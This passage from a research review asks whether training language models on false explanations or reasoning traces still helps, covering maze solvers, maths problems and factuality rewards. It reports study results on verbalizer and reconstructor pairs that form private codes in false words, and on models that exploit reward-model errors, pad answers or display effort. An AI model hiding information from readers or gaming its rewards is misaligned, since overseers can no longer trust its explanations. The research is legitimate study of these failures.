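| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct without an inserted error | Correct after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 20% |
| After ordinary training on final answers | 41% | 19% |
| After training that included flawed first steps | 41% | 24% |

The ordinarily trained model lost about half of its correct answers when an error was inserted, if the two sets of problems are about equally hard. Those answers evidently depended on the written steps. Some of the loss may come from having to continue another model's text, and adding a correct first step from the same source would show how much.

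Amjith and colleagues conclude that practice with flawed steps teaches a model to recover from them. Their evidence is thin. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the improvement from 19 to 24 per cent could be chance. The fall from 20 to 19 per cent after ordinary training is even less informative.

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the false step and worked from the question, in which case the written reasoning had no influence at that point. Or it may have read the step and corrected the error, which would mean it used the reasoning carefully. Only the text after the error can help distinguish these cases, and a model may make a correction without writing it down.

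Inserted errors can also differ from the ones models make themselves. The errors inserted for Qwen3-4B came at the very start, and the model that wrote them was told to choose errors that lead to a wrong answer. In the iGSM problems, where models made their own mistakes, about a third of invalid traces still ended in the right answer. An insertion test measures how much an answer depends on a step, but it cannot show how often a model's own false steps would change the answer.

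## Models trained on explanations known to be false

An edit test shows which claims a finished system relies on, but researchers usually have to estimate which of those claims were false. They can avoid this by choosing the explanations themselves before training, so they know which are false. If a system learns as well from false explanations as from true ones, the explanations' usefulness doesn't depend on their truth. In experiments with descriptions of activations and with reasoning traces, false explanations have often worked nearly as well as true ones, though not on every task.

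### A false starting point for an NLA

Zhang and Turner's false warm start tests how much an NLA depends on the truth of the summaries it first learns from. To produce false summaries, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense instead of stating them. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after "flour or wheat". Claude's summary correctly quoted "wheat" as the text's final word, but it traced arpilleras to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, listed materials that the text never mentions and predicted "barley" as the next word.

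The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries were a much worse starting point for reconstruction, but joint training reduced the gap in FVE from 0.28 to 0.02. The gap in truth also narrowed, from about 21 percentage points to 7, but almost entirely because the ordinary NLA's explanations became less accurate.

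Zhang and Turner publish both NLAs' explanations of a passage on strength training that breaks off partway through the word "exercise". The ordinary NLA's explanation describes marketing for rehabilitation equipment, while the other's describes a book about exercise programmes. Both correctly give "exer" as the last fragment but place it in a longer, made-up quotation. A reader of either explanation would know that the passage was about exercise and where it stopped.

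Denamganaï notes that the study does not address whether a language model is a valid judge of these claims, and the example gives some reason to doubt that it is. The three short paragraphs of an explanation might contain about six claims. If one of them quoted the last word correctly and earned only a fifth of a point, the average would be 3.3 per cent, well above 0.7 per cent. The judge therefore seems to have given almost no credit for correct quotations, and the explanations probably contain more true information than the 0.7 per cent figure suggests.

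### Which falsehoods training removes

Joint training was much better at removing the two additions about Carthage. Claude had worked one of them, a love of the city, into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the pattern of a list to Carthage's merchant networks, but training removed nearly all of this too. After 100 of about 780 rounds, 9 per cent of explanations still mentioned Carthage. By the end, only two in 1,000 did. Neither expressed affection for the city, and one was about Carthage College.

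Zhang and Turner chose the call for Carthage's destruction because nobody would suspect the target model of holding that opinion. If the call had remained in the summaries, it could have made a model appear to have an ideology it does not have. Its removal is therefore reassuring about one kind of error, in which the model writing the summaries adds the same remark to every description.

But training removed the sentence because it wasted limited space, not because it was false. A true sentence that never changed, such as "This passage contains words", would probably have disappeared too. Claude would write the claim about Portuguese fishing villages about arpilleras but not about tax law, so a reconstructor can learn which activations go with it. Together, the experiments suggest that training removes wasted words, and that a false claim can survive if it varies with the text.

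Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for how an NLA can reconstruct activations well from explanations with few true claims. One is that a few true details are enough, especially the final token. In a side experiment, they kept only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds, so a short description of the end is evidently enough for most of the score. However, the experiment does not show how much the final token contributes by itself, because the paragraph also describes the token's role and what should follow.

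Their other hypothesis is that the false claims carry information. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model told to prefer a certain animal also favours certain numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer that animal too. Similarly, Claude's choice of false claims could depend on the text in ways that a reconstructor can use.

Both hypotheses could be partly right. To separate them, a researcher could replace the false claims in finished explanations while keeping the quoted ending, then replace the ending while keeping the false claims. If replacing the false claims hardly affected the reconstruction, the reconstruction would depend mainly on the true details. If it made the reconstruction much worse, a test with an independent receiver would still be needed to rule out a private code.

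### Private codes in stories with known facts

Dingeto ran that last test in a setting where a program can check every claim. The program generates stories from a template with five details: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Each detail comes from a list of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 stories and took its activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation cannot contain the last two details. Dingeto then trained an NLA for this model, first on correct descriptions and then with the usual reconstruction reward.

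In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction scored 0.94 out of 1. The table shows how far the score fell when Dingeto changed each word.

| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
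| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The model had not yet reached the activity, so the verbalizer had no fact to report when it wrote "paint," and the verbalizer and reconstructor could use the activity words for something else. A choice among eight words can carry up to 3 bits of information, and naming one of twelve places takes about 3.6, so the activity word could in principle convey most of the information the reconstructor needs about the place. The experiment shows that the reconstructor relied on "paint," but not what the word stood for.

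Dingeto found false wording of this kind in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. To check whether the wording was a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's explanations. The reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 per cent of claims in the coded positions with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 per cent with the replacement.

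The independent receiver's dependence on true claims did not fall, which suggests that it was not simply worse at reconstruction. Another independent receiver, trained on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of details, gave results within about 0.05 of the first's. The codes therefore seem specific to the pair that trained together rather than to the template.

A lack of information does not explain all the false claims either. In the marketplace stories, simple classifiers recovered some details from the activation 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated the same details correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time.

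Small vocabularies make codes easy to form, because the reconstructor has to learn new meanings for only a few dozen words in nearly identical sentences. In ordinary text, a word such as "market" appears in many contexts, and redefining it would interfere with more of the explanation. Dingeto got a less clear result with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The reconstruction depended on 48 per cent of the verbalizer's words, but only 6 per cent of its words were true of the text. Some of the false words may be codes, and others may be related words that any reader could use. In the story experiments, the codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model with a method called RECAP.

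### Maze solvers trained on traces from other mazes

False reasoning traces can also be useful in training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The correct traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each cell *n* that it might explore next a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

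Here *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start and *h*(*n*) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. The trace records each cell that A\* adds to its list or explores, along with both numbers. A checking program can replay the search to find mistakes.

For the false version, the researchers kept every maze and its correct path but replaced the trace with one from another maze. This trace may start in the wrong place or go straight through a wall. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of mazes for which the models found a valid path. The researchers report a result without traces only for the models trained on mazes that have no loops.

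| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Without loops | Open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Without loops | – | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

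Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones in the first two rows and better in the rest, although none of the traces written by the swapped-trace models was valid. The largest advantages remained when the researchers started from different random weights or shuffled the traces another way.

Training on false traces may work better because the model learns not to depend on the trace. A model trained on correct traces learns to take its path from the search in the trace, so an error in a trace of several thousand tokens can make the answer wrong. Across all the test mazes, the checking program could not parse 36 per cent of the traces from the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops, compared with 10 per cent from its counterpart trained on swapped traces. The swapped model can write a familiar-looking trace for any maze and then work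 out the path from the maze itself.

Results from partly swapped data fit this account. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped more of the traces in a smaller data set, accuracy first fell and then recovered. With every trace swapped, it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but when only some are irrelevant, it has no way to identify in advance which ones to use.

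This account doesn't explain why the models trained on swapped traces did so much better than the model trained without traces. Predicting swapped traces may still have taught the models general facts about mazes, such as which cells are neighbours and how distance works. Writing a long trace also gives a model more computation before it answers. In a review of earlier work, Puduppully and colleagues describe an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as a written chain of thought on a task whose parts a model can solve in parallel, but not on tasks that must be solved one step after another.

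A test with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B favours the idea that models learned basics from the swapped traces. On mazes like those in its training data, Qwen3-8B found a valid path 99.7 per cent of the time after training on paths alone, 98.0 per cent with swapped traces and 100 per cent with correct ones. On mazes with long corridors, the figures were 78.2, 76.6 and 99.3 per cent. Swapped traces thus added nothing to training on paths alone, while correct traces eliminated nearly all the errors on corridor mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the main experiment, because the model did much better after training with swapped traces than before any training on mazes, but it improved just as much after training on paths alone.

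Models trained on correct traces still produced invalid ones. In a separate test with mazes of controlled difficulty, 87.9 per cent of correct paths came with a valid trace when the search was a familiar length. On the hardest mazes, the model found a path 16.2 per cent of the time, and barely half of those paths had a valid trace. The iGSM problems showed the same decline.

### Swapped and scrambled steps in school mathematics

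Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap on those iGSM problems, where a program can check every step against the problem. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar length correctly without writing a single valid trace. But a model trained to answer without any trace got 88 per cent, so the swapped traces slightly reduced accuracy. Nearly half of the test problems needed at most four operations, and the models could evidently solve those without written steps.

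The researchers also tested partly damaged traces, in which they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences and left the rest intact. In the manatee problem, scrambling 30 per cent of the sentences would garble the first two steps, which establish that each manatee has 18 ilea and each marsh 21 manatees, but leave the last three readable. The table shows percentage accuracy by the number of operations a problem needs.

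| Training traces | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100 | 100 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 100 | 82.3 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 100 | 94.4 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

On problems with 20 operations, longer than any in training, the model trained on swapped traces did hardly better than one that always answers 0. Using swapped traces with the same number of operations as the problem made no difference. The content of the trace therefore matters on long problems.

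Scrambling the first 10 per cent of sentences did no measurable harm, even though no trace passed the check. But the check rejects a whole trace if any part is unreadable. The researchers scrambled whole sentences, which put about 21 per cent of the tokens out of order, and the rest still formed readable steps. The scrambled sentences also kept all their names and numbers, so a model might still be able to use them. The result shows that a useful trace need not be a complete, readable derivation. It is much weaker evidence that a trace full of false claims would be useful, and the swapped traces show that on long problems it would not.

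Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped traces failed on harder iGSM problems but generalised well to new kinds of maze. The new mazes had a different layout but the same size, while harder iGSM problems need a longer series of calculations. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass through its layers. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results, and those in a swapped trace don't help because they come from another problem.

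### Correct answers taught with incorrect reasons

The same question arises in *distillation*, where a small model learns from another system's worked answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used a program to write short traces for three sets of questions. Each trace named the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. In the incorrect version, the type and the fact were both wrong, but the final answer was still correct.

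One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. One model trained on incorrect traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then correctly named the museum. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
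|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events at the same time | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Events at the same time | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Events at the same time | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Short reading puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Short reading puzzles | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

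Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, so the study does not show that false reasons are generally better. But true reasons can make answers worse, as they did by seven points for Qwen3-1.7B on the questions about time. A model that learns to rely on the fact it cites will answer wrongly when it picks the wrong fact, as in the mazes, whereas a model trained on irrelevant facts can ignore them and answer directly from the passage.

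Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, because a statistical test found no significant relationship between them. But a nonsignificant result does not establish independence. The test also used models whose training data always paired incorrect traces with correct answers, so a strong relationship would have been surprising.

The traces these models wrote were also more accurate than the ones they had learned from. By the study's measure, Qwen3-1.7B still cited the right fact for 57 per cent of the questions about time, and Llama-3.2-1B did so for 74 per cent. The comparison is therefore partly between more and less accurate traces, rather than between true and false ones.

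### How much falsehood a model tolerates

Many solutions that end in a wrong answer consist mostly of correct steps. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a larger model solve competition maths problems and trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on its solutions. The small model reached 23 per cent accuracy after training only on solutions with right answers, 19 per cent after training only on solutions with wrong answers, and 17 per cent after training on correct solutions written by people. On easier school problems, training on the solutions with wrong answers led to accuracy 11 points higher than training on the human ones.

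Chandra and colleagues think that text written by a similar model is easier for a model to learn from than text written by people. When they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content, accuracy rose from 17 to 20 per cent. This gain is uncertain, because the test has only 500 problems and both figures are the highest accuracy reached during training. But the comparison shows why a study of truth should keep the style of the explanations constant.

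The training data mixed solutions with right answers and deliberately flawed ones containing invented formulas and false lemmas. The same larger model wrote both kinds.

| Share of flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before this training, the model had solved 12 per cent of the problems without examples in the prompt, so training on the flawed solutions alone made it worse. But those solutions also ended in wrong answers, and the model may have learned from those too. To measure the effect of the false steps alone, the researchers would have had to end each flawed solution with the right answer.

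Truth also mattered in Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Three models averaged 36 per cent after training on solutions that reached the target and 18 per cent after training on solutions that missed it. Here, too, the solutions that reached the target had both better reasoning and better answers.

### What carries over to larger models

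A reconstruction reward treats false claims the same way at any model size, so larger models could also produce the uninformative or coded claims seen in small experiments, but the rates don't carry over. Zhang and Turner used one small target model and deliberately terrible summaries, which no developer would choose. The Opus 4.6 NLA, whose warm start used ordinary summaries, makes far more true claims than theirs and has a lower FVE of 0.61. Zhang and Turner's finding matters for larger NLAs mainly because it suggests that joint training would not correct a subtler error in the summaries, as long as the error varied with the text and helped the reconstructor.

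The benefit of training on false reasoning traces seems to shrink in larger, pretrained models. Swapped traces raised accuracy from 10 to 83 per cent for maze solvers that started from random weights, but gave Qwen3-8B no improvement over training on the answers alone. On questions about time, incorrect traces gave the best results for two small models and the worst for Llama-3.1-8B. These are only two comparisons, and even the larger models are far smaller than leading systems. But the results fit the idea that false traces mostly help models that still have to learn the basics of a task or that can answer without a trace.

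Developers of leading models use long traces mainly for problems that a model cannot solve in one pass. The closest parallel in these experiments is the longer iGSM problems, where false traces did not help and correct ones raised accuracy from 18 to 83 per cent. To solve such problems, a model needs enough correct intermediate results in the trace to reach the answer. Scrambling the opening sentences did no harm, which suggests that not every claim in the trace needs to be true.

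## Rewarding each step and each claim in written answers

The evidence is mixed on whether rewarding a model for right answers also improves the steps it takes to reach them. It might, because a model needs correct intermediate results to solve a long problem. Researchers have also tried rewarding each step of a solution and each claim in an answer directly.

### When a reward for right answers improves the steps

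Researchers often measure progress by Pass@*K*, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem ends in the right answer. Models trained with an outcome reward do better on a single attempt, but the untrained model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that the untrained model reaches many of its right answers through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, counts an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer are both right. If *D* of *G* attempts meet this standard, then:

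CoT-Pass@*K* = 1 − (ways to choose *K* of the other *G* − *D* attempts) / (ways to choose *K* of all *G* attempts)

Suppose four of ten attempts end in the right answer, but only one of the four has sound reasoning. With five attempts, Pass@*K* is 98 per cent and CoT-Pass@*K* is 50 per cent.

On two recent sets of competition problems, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of the untrained one on the stricter measure, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap remained when a solution counted only if a judge model approved it in every check. The advantage was less clear on two sets of problems that the untrained model could already solve within a few attempts, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

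Valmeekam and colleagues got a different result with their maze solvers. They trained the finished models further on 10,000 new mazes, this time with reinforcement learning. The table shows percentages for test mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

| Mazes and original traces | Paths found before | Paths found after | Valid traces among these before | Valid traces among these after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
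| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Randomly placed walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, accuracy rose by 33 points while the share of valid traces almost halved. The share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace also fell, from 46 to 39 per cent, so the model starting to solve harder mazes with poor traces cannot fully explain the decline. In the first row, the same share rose from 78 to 88 per cent, so the training does not always damage traces.

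Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how strict the tests are. The maze checker rejects a trace for a single mistake. If a trace has 1,000 entries and mistakes are independent, a fall in accuracy from 99.98 to 99.92 per cent per entry reduces the share of valid traces from about 81 to 43 per cent. A model judging ordinary prose would probably not notice such a small change.

The other part is whether a correct step improves the chance of a right answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this for a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step. For each choice, they define a ratio:

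ρ = (chance of a right answer if the model takes the step) / (chance if it does not)

An outcome reward makes the step more likely when ρ is above 1 and less likely when ρ is below 1. If correct steps have a clear advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the trace's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on wrong steps.

In the maze experiment, a complete valid trace guarantees a correct path, because the checker also requires the two to match. But one wrong entry may hardly affect the model's chance of finding a path, since the models trained on swapped traces find paths without any valid trace. The ratio for that entry is then close to 1, so the reward does little to keep it accurate.

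The ratio can also favour an error. In the earlier shirt problem, the price falls from 40 euros to 30 and then to 24. Suppose a model wrongly takes 4 euros off for the second discount 80 per cent of the time and works out the correct amount otherwise. It then reaches 24 only 20 per cent of the time after correctly writing 30 for the first discount, but 80 per cent of the time after wrongly writing 28. The ratio for the correct step is 0.25, so training on this problem would make that step rarer. Practice on shirts with many different prices would remove the wrong step's advantage, because the two errors would seldom cancel out.

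A model may also be able to answer without its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut each reasoning trace short at every token and measured how much this changed the model's probability of giving its final answer. The model's dependence on the trace fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the finished traces had little influence and gave an outside reader little information, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning. On the other tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

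*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a result between those of Wen and Valmeekam. After training on final answers, models made fewer errors within individual steps on school maths problems, mainly on those they had newly learned to solve. According to the study, this shows better local consistency but does not establish that whole solutions are valid.

### Labels for individual steps

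A *process reward* scores each intermediate step, and early versions relied on people to label the steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, found that feedback on final answers alone led to similar accuracy with less labelling, but feedback on steps was needed for sound reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4 per cent from their system contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0 per cent from the best earlier system. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. Both teams used their labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores new steps without a person.

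Reference solutions can replace human labels when a problem has a standard series of calculations. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a process reward equal to the share of its steps that matched such a solution. They reduced the reward for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps that match the reference |
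|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The process reward improved accuracy by ten points but produced the fewest valid traces. The paper's abstract states the opposite about the traces, but its results do not support this. The traces differed in length from the reference by about six steps on average, mostly because they were longer, and they often contradicted themselves. Checking each calculation separately against a reference does not reveal when two steps are incompatible. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have prevented this problem, although the figures for traces come from only 45 problems. More outcome reward did not help further. An equal mixture reached 57.4 per cent accuracy, and a mixture with only 10 per cent process reward reached 49.3 per cent, less than the outcome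 reward alone.

### Estimating a step's value from later success

Developers can also estimate labels without people or reference solutions. They stop a solution after a step, have a model continue it several times and record how often the continuations reach the right answer. One common rule labels the step correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds.

This measures how useful the step is to that model, not whether the step is true. Suppose that the model notices and repairs a certain false step 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is:

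1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 0.57

The false step therefore usually gets the label "correct". Now suppose a true step comes early in a hard problem, which the model finishes correctly only 5 per cent of the time. The probability that all eight continuations fail is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.66, so the true step usually gets the label "wrong". A stronger model would finish the problem more often but also repair more false steps.

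In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correct for both kinds of error. A judge model identifies continuations that reach the right answer only by revising the step, and these no longer count in the step's favour. The process reward model then trains on the labels and replaces those that its own predictions strongly contradict. They tested the trained model on ProcessBench, which involves finding the first wrong step in a solution or recognizing that there is none. The score, out of 100, is low if the model does badly on either flawed or sound solutions. It rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 with both changes.

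In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model without using continuations. The model estimates the probability of an error at each point in a solution, and training combines these estimates into one prediction of whether the final answer is wrong. The highest estimates count most because one bad step is enough to make a solution wrong. With the same base model and training solutions, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for labels from continuations.

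The method assumes that a solution with the right answer has no wrong steps, so it would treat the two cancelling errors in the shirt problem as sound. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method still does worse than training on human labels. They also warn that a model trained against a process reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If a judge misses a certain kind of false step, reinforcement learning won't penalize it and may make it more common.

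### Rubrics, sub-questions and formal proofs

A rubric gives the judge something specific to look for. In their work on step-wise rewards, Xie, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each of 16,000 problems several times and compare its successful and failed attempts. GPT-5 then wrote a rubric for each problem, listing good steps, likely mistakes and optional extras. During training, a judge linked each rubric item to a step in the model's solution. Each step's reward depended on how the step compared with the same step in other attempts. The researchers added this reward to a separate one for the final answer.

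Qwen3-8B averaged 67.3 per cent across six maths benchmarks with the best outcome-only training, 69.0 per cent with one rubric score for the whole solution, and 72.5 per cent with a score for each step. The single score encouraged the model to display effort, and it kept repeating or correcting itself in 48 per cent of its solutions to one set of problems. Scoring each step reduced this to 27 per cent.

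The evidence that the steps became more accurate is weaker. On 30 competition problems, the model with a single rubric score got 12 right answers, two of which had a wrong step. The model with step scores got 14 right answers, and the judge found no wrong steps in them. But even if one in six right answers still contained a wrong step, 14 right answers would all be free of them by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

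Sub-questions with known answers allow a program to check part of the reasoning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, break hard problems into such questions, and an answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right. For the shirt problem, the sub-question could be the price after the first discount:

| Price after first discount | Final price | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (right) | 24 (right) | 1 |
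| 30 (right) | 26 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| 28 (wrong) | 24 (right) | 0 |

The third row is the solution whose errors cancel out, which an outcome reward would score as perfect. With these rewards, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 65.9 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for an outcome reward alone. A second stage of training rewarded solutions for having a high share of useful steps, but only if the answer was right. That share rose from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent, and accuracy barely changed. The judge marked down mechanical or redundant steps as well as wrong ones, so the second stage did not reward truth alone.

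In a formal language such as Lean, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so rewarding accepted proofs also rewards valid steps. The program does not check comments in English or whether the formal statement matches the original question. Proofs in ordinary language need a human or model grader, and the effects of training depend on the grader's rules. Penalising mistakes in abandoned attempts discourages the model from exploring in writing, while grading only the final argument leaves false claims in earlier attempts unpenalised.

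### Which claims a factuality reward keeps

For answers about the world, checking each claim against a source is the equivalent of labeling each step. Min and colleagues introduced the FActScore method in 2023 to evaluate biographies, and later training rewards were based on it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how the method developed. In 2024, SAFE extended FActScore to other subjects and added a check that each claim was relevant. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that a source could verify and compares them with web search results.

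Turning such a score into a reward requires deciding how to combine the claims. Suppose a model could include three claims in an answer, which are independently true with probabilities 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. The table shows the expected reward under four rules.

| Claims included | Share of claims that are true | 1 for true, −1 for false | 1 for true, −3 for false | 1 only if all are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
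| The first | **0.95** | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.95** |
| The first two | 0.875 | 1.5 | **1.0** | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.783 | **1.7** | 0.4 | 0.456 |

Rewarding the share of true claims favours the shortest answer, because every less certain claim lowers the average. If a true claim instead earns 1 and a false one costs λ, a claim with probability *p* adds *p* − λ(1 − *p*) to the expected reward. This is positive when:

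*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model should include all three claims. With λ = 3 the threshold rises to 0.75, so the model should leave out the third. A developer can therefore choose λ according to how much harm a false claim would do.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which each claim scores 1 if true and 0 if false, minus a fixed penalty ε. Including a claim raises the expected reward when its probability of being true is above ε. Without the penalty, even a claim with a 1 per cent chance of being true would raise the expected reward, so a model could score higher by writing many bad guesses.

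The all-or-nothing rule in the last column resembles a baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. Such a rule gives no credit for extra detail, so something else has to prevent very short answers. In the baseline, training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines three terms. If *F* of the *T* claims in an answer have support, then:

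reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

Here λ and μ are weights. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards quality and relevance. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes which claims are worth including. For the three claims in the example, the expected value of the first term is 0.475 with one claim, 0.583 with two and 0.588 with three. This term alone therefore slightly favours including all three, whereas the plain share of true claims is highest with one.

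### What factuality training has achieved

The original papers report that training on rewards like these makes answers more factual. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five such methods, and none of the published results held up in full. They then trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and had it write 490 biographies. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that the developers have already scored for factuality. Amatya and colleagues call the method with the three-part reward FactGRPO. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions with a known answer.

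| Training | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Average precision | Average precision, irrelevant claims excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

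Precision is the share of claims in each biography that are supported, averaged over biographies, so it differs from the ratio of the previous two columns. FAITH had the highest precision but averaged less than half a supported claim per biography, because its training taught the model to give extremely short answers. KnowRL made more claims but was less accurate. The other three methods produced fewer supported claims than the original model and did not improve precision. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant advantage over the original model on a score that combines precision with the number of supported, relevant claims.

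The result is evidence against the published claims, but it doesn't settle whether the rewards work. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, used small add-on modules instead of full retraining, and had less computation than the original studies. When they tried to reproduce FactGRPO in its original setting, for example, they could run only a tenth of the training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The original study had reported increases in both.

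The check also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. Much of what it counts as false is therefore true but hard to confirm from search results. A reward based on this check would discourage obscure facts along with invented ones. The choice of source matters too, as checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points.

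Padding is another problem. In FactGRPO, 36 per cent of the biographies contained supported claims that did not address the request, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The reward included a term for relevance, but the term for supported claims outweighed it. A reward that adds 1 for each true claim has the same weakness, because a model would almost certainly gain by adding "Paris is in France" to any biography.

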